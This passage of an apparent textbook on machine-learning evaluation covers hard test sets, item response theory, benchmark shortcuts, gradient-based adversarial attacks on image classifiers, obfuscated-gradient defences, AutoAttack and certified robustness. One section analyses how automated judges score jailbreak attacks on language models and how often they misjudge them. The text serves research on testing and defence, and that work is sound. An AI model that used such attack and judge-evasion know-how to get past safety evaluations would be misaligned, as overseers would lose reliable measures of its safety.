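The third criterion is a good reason to want harder items, because only a very large test set can detect small gains when accuracy is near 100%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

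Difficulty doesn't make a test set more informative if it comes from wrong labels or one model's quirks. Bowman and Dahl consider contrast sets promising because experts fill gaps in an ordinary test set and keep its existing examples.

### Holding out rare examples

Researchers can also make a dataset harder without writing anything new, by choosing which examples to keep out of training. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, train models on common examples and test them on rare ones. They use the language model GPT-2 to score each input $x$, made up of the words $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

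$$s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the log of the probability that GPT-2 gives to the next word. The lowest-scoring inputs become the test set.

Every additional word lowers the score, so a long input can look rare even if its words are ordinary. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.1, the input has a probability of $10^{-20}$. A five-word input with four such words and one with a probability of $10^{-6}$ has a far higher probability, $10^{-10}$. To separate rarity from length, Godbole and Jia also made versions that group inputs of similar length and take the least likely from each group.

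On SNLI, an older inference dataset, the model ELECTRA-large scored 91.0% with a random split and 81.6% with the length-controlled one. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.7% to 84.4%, so part of the model's drop reflects items that are harder for people too. Some of the rare examples that another model, RoBERTa-large, got wrong required knowing that Lincoln Logs are a toy or that zip-lining is exciting. A few others had ambiguous or wrong labels.

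A mismatch between training and test data can't explain the drop by itself, because ELECTRA-large scored 97.4% when Godbole and Jia swapped the two parts, training it on the rare examples and testing it on the common ones. But failing on the rare examples doesn't show which ability the model lacks, because these examples also tend to have unusual words and, when length isn't controlled for, more complicated grammar.

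The method seems to avoid the unfair ranking that troubled Bowman and Dahl. Godbole and Jia also trained GPT-2 to turn questions into database queries on the SPIDER dataset. GPT-2 scored 9.3 points below another model, T5, with a random split and 8.8 points below it with the likelihood split. Choosing the test items did not put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, probably because it ranked the questions by how unusual they were and not by whether it could answer them.

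### Separating difficulty from discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, gives each item one number for how hard it is and another for how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}},$$

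where $\beta$ is the item's difficulty and $\alpha$ its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Suppose two models have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5, and an item has a difficulty of 1. If its discrimination is 2, the weaker model solves it with probability $1/(1+e^{1}) \approx 27\%$ and the stronger one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$. If its discrimination is only 0.2, the probabilities are about 48% and 52%. The two items are equally difficult, but the second gives almost no evidence about which model is better. At a difficulty of 5, even the item with high discrimination is useless for comparing these models, since both would solve it less than 0.1% of the time.

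Researchers estimate these numbers from a table showing which models answered which items correctly. A negative discrimination means that better models do worse on an item, which often points to a mistake in the answer key. Researchers can't use the theory to estimate a model's ability from a test made only of that model's errors, because the model scores zero on those items whatever its ability. They need items selected for some reason other than the model's failure on them.

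Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, used a simpler measure, the average error of many models on each item. A model's overall accuracy is its accuracy $R(h)$ at each difficulty level $h$, weighted by the share $p(h)$ of items at that level:

$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h).$$

A model that answers 95% of easy items and 60% of hard items correctly scores 88% on a test where 80% of the items are easy. The same model scores 74% if only 40% of the items are easy. Someone who knows the original mix can reweight the results and recover the 88%.

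The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They built a harder dataset in which half the images were an ordinary sample and the other half were the hardest of the remaining images. A network trained and tested on this dataset scored 69.05%. Reweighting by difficulty predicted that it would score 76.42% on ordinary images, and it scored 76.69%. A network trained on ordinary images scored 77.11%, so the harder training data made little difference. It lowered the accuracy of a simpler kind of network more, to 33.84% on ordinary images, compared with 43.24% after ordinary training.

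Reweighting works only if the items at each difficulty level are a fair sample of the original items at that level. When the researchers chose equal numbers of hard images from each Fashion-MNIST clothing class, the predicted accuracy for one network was 78.75%, nearly 4 points above the measured 74.97%. Adversarial NLI is even further from a fair sample, because workers wrote new statements to exploit particular models.

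Godbole and Jia made a similar calculation for SPIDER, using a version of their split without the length control. T5 scored 80.6% with a random split and 64.8% on the rare questions, which included more of the dataset's "extra hard" queries. Reweighting the random-split results to match that mix gives 77.2%, so the larger share of hard queries explains only about 3 of the 16 points lost. T5 did worse on the rare questions at every difficulty rating.

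### How larger models did in 2023

Gupta and colleagues compared more than 20 models across these kinds of test, starting with 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers. In 14 pairs, the test data came from a different source than the training data, but at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than 3 points on the other source. Unfamiliar data is therefore not always harder, and researchers could learn little more about distribution shift from these pairs.

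Models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data scored at most 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. CheckList also revealed faults that ordinary scores did not show. All 19 models trained to detect duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, but one scored only 51% on CheckList, and none got above 60% on seven of the individual tests. Larger models usually did better, though accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next.

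Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, beat the 2020 models on almost all the original tests, but its consistency on the contrast sets did not improve on every dataset and remained low on all of them except IMDb, a set of film reviews. Prompting it to write out its reasoning did not improve its consistency on any dataset. These results predate models trained for long reasoning, so they don't show how current models would do.

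### Training on the test set to find shortcuts

A test can look hard and still let models succeed without the ability it is meant to measure. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, say designers should look for such shortcuts before releasing a benchmark. Their method is for questions about images and videos, and uses a language model that sees only the text.

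The designer divides the test questions into five parts, trains a language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scores it on the fifth. After five rounds, one for each part, every question has a score from a copy of the model that did not train on it. The gain over the model's original score measures how much a model can learn from patterns in the test itself. With Qwen2-7B, the procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark with 5,130 questions.

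| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave strong patterns in the answers. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is books, the answer is books in 60 of 64 cases. MMMU has few patterns of this kind, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from what it already knew. A benchmark can therefore have few of these patterns and still fail to test vision.

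A model can learn the same patterns through ordinary training, without access to the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the video.

They then wrote filters that removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap, which reflects how much the video helps, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average.

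This makes the benchmark a better test of vision for that model, but the gap hardly changed for models that had scored low without the video. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, since they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate test and had not checked whether the pruning introduced new patterns.

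## How should robustness to attacks be measured?

A harder test set is still fixed, but an attacker chooses each input to fool a particular model. A robustness score therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. The claim that a model is "75% robust" means little without the threat model, the attack used, and the amount of effort the attacker made.

### What a robustness figure must state

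A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to achieve. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's design and training method and send it queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second. Researchers still have to report how much effort went into the attack, because any model looks robust against a weak one.

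The standard attack makes small changes to an image's pixels. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common threat model, the attacker may change each number by up to 8. Researchers write this as an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit is 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Within this limit, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or change all 3,072 equally by at most about 2.3 of the 255 steps.

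Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right under every allowed change. It equals one minus the worst-case risk from earlier, estimated on the test set. Here, the allowed set $A(x)$ contains every image within the chosen limit.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient of the loss to choose which pixels to change. For each of the 3,072 pixel values, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The 0-or-1 loss doesn't work for this because a slight change hardly ever alters the model's answer. Attackers usually replace it with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

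Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows the gradient in small steps. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
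4. Move any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{t}), y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{A(x)}$ is the projection. Suppose a colour value is 100, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and the step size is 2. A random start puts it at 103. If higher values keep raising the loss, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Ten steps can move a value by 20, which is enough to cross the whole range.

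With a linear model, a single jump to the edge of the range would work just as well, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes along the way, so small steps usually reach a higher loss. Each change to the input is tiny, but thousands can add up, as the small shifts to the green background patches did in the cow and camel example.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

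PGD can also help train a more robust model. In adversarial training, each step first runs PGD on the current images, then adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train networks that kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves a weakness, since anyone can check that the model gets the altered image wrong, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. If each of 3,072 colour values can take 17 whole-number settings, from 8 below the original to 8 above, a photograph has about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. PGD examines a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Because any particular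 attack can miss errors, accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate proves a lower bound.

Several attacks together can give a tighter bound on robust accuracy than the best of them alone. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and one attack breaks images 1 to 4 while another breaks images 4 to 7. Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker could use whichever works on a given image, which leaves 30%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way.

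Strong attacks miss different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an established combination of attacks when only a limited number of pixels may be altered. Across several CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases that the combination missed, and the combination succeeded in 263 that the new attack missed.

### The defences of 2018

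PGD works only if the gradient gives a useful search direction. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, all presented without proof as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly while staying within the original threat models.

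One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Because a slight change to the value leaves the code the same, the gradient is zero or undefined. The researchers used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

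Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random change was unreliable for the next. Averaging the gradient over many random changes solved this. Against random resizing and padding, accuracy fell to zero even when an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
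|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The original tests missed these weaknesses because they used weak attacks or ruled out stronger ones. One randomised defence was tested with a single gradient step and a single random draw. Resizing and padding was tested with a few fixed patterns, and a broader attack was dismissed as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend's evaluation ruled out an attack on the full system because the system's gradients vanish over a long calculation. Thermometer encoding faced a weak attack in both training and testing, and its combination with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone.

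Adversarial training was one of the two methods that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, in line with the original claim. The other method was a variant of adversarial training, and its designers had claimed much less robustness for it.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a spoiled gradient:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
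- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger allowed change doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Each is a sign of a poor search, because an attacker with more knowledge or more freedom should never do worse. The thermometer paper contained such a sign. Its white-box attack left the network with 80% accuracy, but images that fooled a different network left it with only 67%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies these attacks to voting, one network kept 16% accuracy against an attack that could change every pixel by any amount. Such an attacker could turn any picture into any other, so the 16% reflects a failure of the attack.

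Some researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still owe its score to obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already expressed the same reservation.

### Adaptive attacks

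An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of the particular defence. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, and only the threat model limits the attack. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack, much as a researcher who tunes a model on the test set needs a new test set.

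By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each built on a different idea. One, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, so a slight change to the image switches many of them on or off. Others used groups of diverse networks, error-correcting codes or a Fourier transform of the image.

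Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences. For most of them, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail. It does show that a paper could include an adaptive attack, pass peer review at a top conference, and still greatly overstate a model's robustness.

The technical tools already existed, but the original researchers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many attacks were also more complicated than necessary, which made it hard to see why they failed. Attacks also commonly used a loss that does not measure whether they succeed. Suppose a model chooses among ten classes. One altered image leaves the correct class at 40% and spreads the rest evenly, at about 7% each. Another leaves the correct class at 45%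 but gives a single rival 50%. Cross-entropy is higher for the first image (0.92 against 0.80), so a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would choose it, even though only the second image fools the model.

Adaptive attacks can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image to remove the attacker's changes. Under adaptive attacks, the accuracy of one defence collapsed, while two that rebuild more realistic images lost little accuracy. Attacks using true gradients were the strongest, or nearly the strongest, against the realistic kind, which is some evidence that its robustness did not come from hidden gradients.

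Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. That now looks too strong, since language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) broke some published image defences, though not others.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Two defences are hard to compare if each needs its own attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a common minimum test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and the user has no settings to choose.

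The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps to explore the allowed set. At intervals, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continue from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against defences that make gradients unreliable.

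One of the PGD versions also replaces cross-entropy, which can fail for a very confident model. If the correct class leads its rival by 10 in the model's raw scores, the rival's probability is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the lead to 100 and cuts that probability to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The model gives the same answers as before, but rounding on a computer can turn its gradient into zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

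$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12 (the correct class), 9 and 2, the loss is $-3/10$, and it stays at $-3/10$ if all the scores are ten times as large. It is positive only when the model is wrong, so it also avoids the mismatch in the ten-class example.

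Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They present it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) says that testing defences with AutoAttack has become "an unwritten rule".

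RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack works well on them. These are largely the designs that misled researchers in 2018. The rules may exclude a defence that works, but Croce and colleagues valued reliable scores over covering every idea. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score. For the leading model of 2021, a stronger combination of attacks lowered the score only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

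*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list. The most robust scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. It therefore misclassifies about 6% of images without an attack, and AutoAttack can make it misclassify another 18%. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on unaltered images, so choosing the most robust model means giving up nearly 6 points there. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the ten most robust models average 78% on unaltered images, 13 points below the best ordinary model.

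Progress at the top of the CIFAR-10 list has slowed, as all 98 models date from 2024 or earlier. Sources from 2026 disagree about which model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, while Bunzel names one that uses MeanSparse, a step that researchers can add to a finished network. Both models are of the same type and size, so the leader may be Bartoldson's network with that step added. *MeanSparse* (2024) explains that the step blocks small variations in a network's internal values. This also removes some of the gradient, so the gain of about one point depends on how carefully people have attacked that specific step.

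Even small differences in procedure affect comparisons of robustness scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's for the same models.

### Are small pixel changes the right threat model?

The pixel test depends on the correct answer staying the same for every image in the allowed set. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the answer sometimes changes. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to predict how robustness grows. Their best network reached 74%, but the curves levelled off near 90%. They then showed people images that had fooled this network and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no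 longer fit their original label, such as a picture of a horse that no longer looked like one.

A model that classifies images as well as a person would then score about 90%, not 100%. Some of the attack's successes are not errors by the model, so the measured score can be lower than the true robust accuracy. The human study was small, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that confuse people more. Invalid images can't account for the whole gap between 74% and 90%. The researchers estimate that closing that gap with existing methods would take around $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

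A broader objection is that few real attackers work this way. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, tilt it or draw on it, and has no reason to keep each colour value within 8 of the original. Most outsiders also don't have the model's weights. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 28% of images against four robust ImageNet models, while seven black-box attacks, which don't use the weights, each succeeded on about 1% or fewer. Among the leading models, the one that did best against AutoAttack did not do best against black-box attacks, so the leaderboard may rank models wrongly for someone who faces only outsiders.

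Croce and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient", and point to work on other changes, such as shifts in colour or position. The case for the test is that a defence that fails against small changes is unlikely to hold against an attacker who can do more. This follows if the attacker can make all the same pixel changes as well as others, because robust accuracy cannot rise when more changes are allowed. The argument does not cover an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot adjust every pixel in a car's camera, because neither set of changes contains the other.

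A high score under one distance measure also transfers poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distance measures and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. The pixel test is therefore better at exposing a weak defence than at showing that a system is safe to use.

### When a program judges whether the attack worked

Stronger adaptive testing has also lowered the reported robustness of language models. Their robustness is harder to measure because scoring an attack requires reading the output and deciding whether the model complied with a harmful request, rather than just comparing two labels. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to make this decision. If the judge flags harmless text, it counts failed attacks as successes, and the measured robustness is no longer an upper bound.

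*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares automated judges with people. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and collected responses from four open models under five attack methods. One automated judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and hired people to label the other 4,272. Labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers and the hired labellers agreed on 95% of the harmful-or-not decisions.

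By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful. That would mean nearly four in five flags were false alarms, but the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, so the figure needs to be confirmed.

The main comparison used four other judges and 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

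A stricter threshold for calling a response harmful would not help much. On one model's responses, the judge JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance. Asking several judges did not solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17%, 23% and 30% of the time.

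The title overstates the result somewhat, because one judge had already misjudged or flagged every response in the sample. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, which judges recognise easily. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, and a judge gets all of them right but only half of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95% overall and 50% on a sample like this one. A judge with high overall accuracy can still give an unreliable success rate for an attack, because that rate depends on the doubtful cases.

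False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack makes many attempts and one flag counts as success. As in Liang's 1% argument, rare errors add up over many tries, so even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will probably flag at least one in a set of 1,000. The study corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the highest success rate to last place.

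That correction is rough. If half of all flags are right and their errors are independent, a request with four flags has about a 94% chance that at least one is right, so multiplying by 50% would be far too harsh. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled them.

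They also released ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges did better, with an average accuracy of 70%. Accuracy on new data would probably be lower, because the researchers chose these requests using the same labels they then used to measure accuracy. Requests that are easy to judge may also leave out subtler harms such as propaganda, so a model's robustness on ReliableBench could differ from its robustness in general.

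## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

For some models, researchers can prove that no change allowed by the threat model will alter the model's answer to a given input. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it applies to every allowed change, however an attacker finds it. For certified inputs, this would answer Liang's 1% argument, since an attacker could search the allowed changes forever without finding one that changes the answer.

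Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly with a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an example without a certificate may still be safe if the proof method was too weak to show it. Accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound. If a model classifies 650 of 1,000 test images correctly with a certificate and still classifies 850 correctly under the best attack, its robust accuracy on those images is between 65% and 85%.

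A certificate proves that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. The paper also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A linear model is easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but that distance may be tiny. Certified accuracy is also still an estimate from held-out data. The proofs cover only the test images, so any conclusion about new images depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

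An exact check would close the gap between the two bounds, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2018, an exact check could take hours for one image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden units. Most certificates therefore use an upper limit on the damage any allowed change could do, which is faster to compute.

### Bounding a two-layer network

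Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, found an upper limit on how much an attack can change the scores of a network with one hidden layer. Let $m(x)$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The model is right when $m(x)$ is negative for every wrong class. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. If the slope of $m$ with respect to each pixel were fixed, the attacker could raise $m$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. With $m(x) = -3$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and absolute slopes that sum to 25, $m$ could rise to at most $-0.5$, so the image would be safe. If the absolute slopes summed to 40, the limit would be $+1$ and the image could not be certified.

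The slopes are not fixed, because each hidden unit can switch on or off as the image changes. The researchers therefore looked for the largest possible sum over all on-off patterns:

$$\max_{s,\,t}\ \sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij}\, s_i t_j .$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from pixel $j$ to hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ is that unit's effect on $m$. $s_i$ lies between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and $t_j$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, gives the direction in which pixel $j$ changes. With 500 hidden units there are $2^{500}$ on/off patterns, far too many to check. The bound is also somewhat pessimistic, since it includes patterns that no allowed change could produce.

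A semidefinite relaxation replaces this maximum with one that a computer can find efficiently. It turns each variable into an arrow of length at most 1 and each product of two variables into the dot product of two arrows. For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ must each be $+1$ or $-1$, and we want to maximize $-(ab + bc + ca)$. At least two of the numbers must be equal, so the best value is 1. Three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another have dot products of $-\tfrac12$, which gives 1.5. The relaxed maximum may be too high, but it is never lower than the true one, because arrows that all lie on one line behave like ordinary numbers.

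The calculation depends only on the network's weights, so it has to be run once for each pair of classes rather than once for each image. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each pair took about ten minutes.

On an ordinary network the limit was too high to be useful, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to keep it low. They added the limit to the training loss, using an equivalent form in which any setting of some extra variables gives a valid upper limit. The training algorithm could then adjust those variables along with the weights, without solving the whole optimisation problem at each step. Adversarial training instead minimises the damage done by one particular attack, which is a lower limit on the worst case. Training can reduce that lower limit by finding weights on which the attack happens to fail, even if other attacks would succeed. An inaccurate upper limit makes weights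 look worse than they are, so training tends to avoid those weights.

The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of ordinary MNIST digits. The certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised the error to about 15%, so the true error under the worst such attack was between about 15% and 35%.

The researchers also obtained a network of the same design from Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, who had trained it with a different bound based on linear programs.

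| Bound used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Guaranteed by the semidefinite bound | Guaranteed by the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each network can be certified only by the method it was trained with, so a low certified score is weak evidence that a network is fragile. A third network of the same design, trained adversarially, kept 89% accuracy under PGD, yet neither method could certify it to any useful degree. The linear method's guarantee is close to its network's tested score, but that network withstands PGD less well than the adversarially trained one. Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can therefore make it less robust than adversarial training would, and the proof can also underestimate its robustness.

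The 35% figure partly reflects the small network. Kolter and Wong's method also worked on a four-layer network, for which they proved a maximum error of 5.7%. Later in 2018, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan and colleagues extended their own approach to networks with more layers and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks that had not been trained with it. But classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and none of these guarantees covers a tilted digit or a pixel change slightly over the limit.

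### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value. If the network gives the winning answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

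$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. An attacker with that budget could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

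The proof limits how quickly an attacker can win votes. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The worst network for the defender has a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack, with 90% of the original cloud on the correct side. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. A change of length 0.3 moves the cloud 0.6 standard deviations towards the boundary and leaves 75% of the votes correct. At a length of 0.64, the vote is tied. No other network that starts with 90% of the votes loses them faster, so the result holds for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

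Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 90,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius drops to 0.63. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

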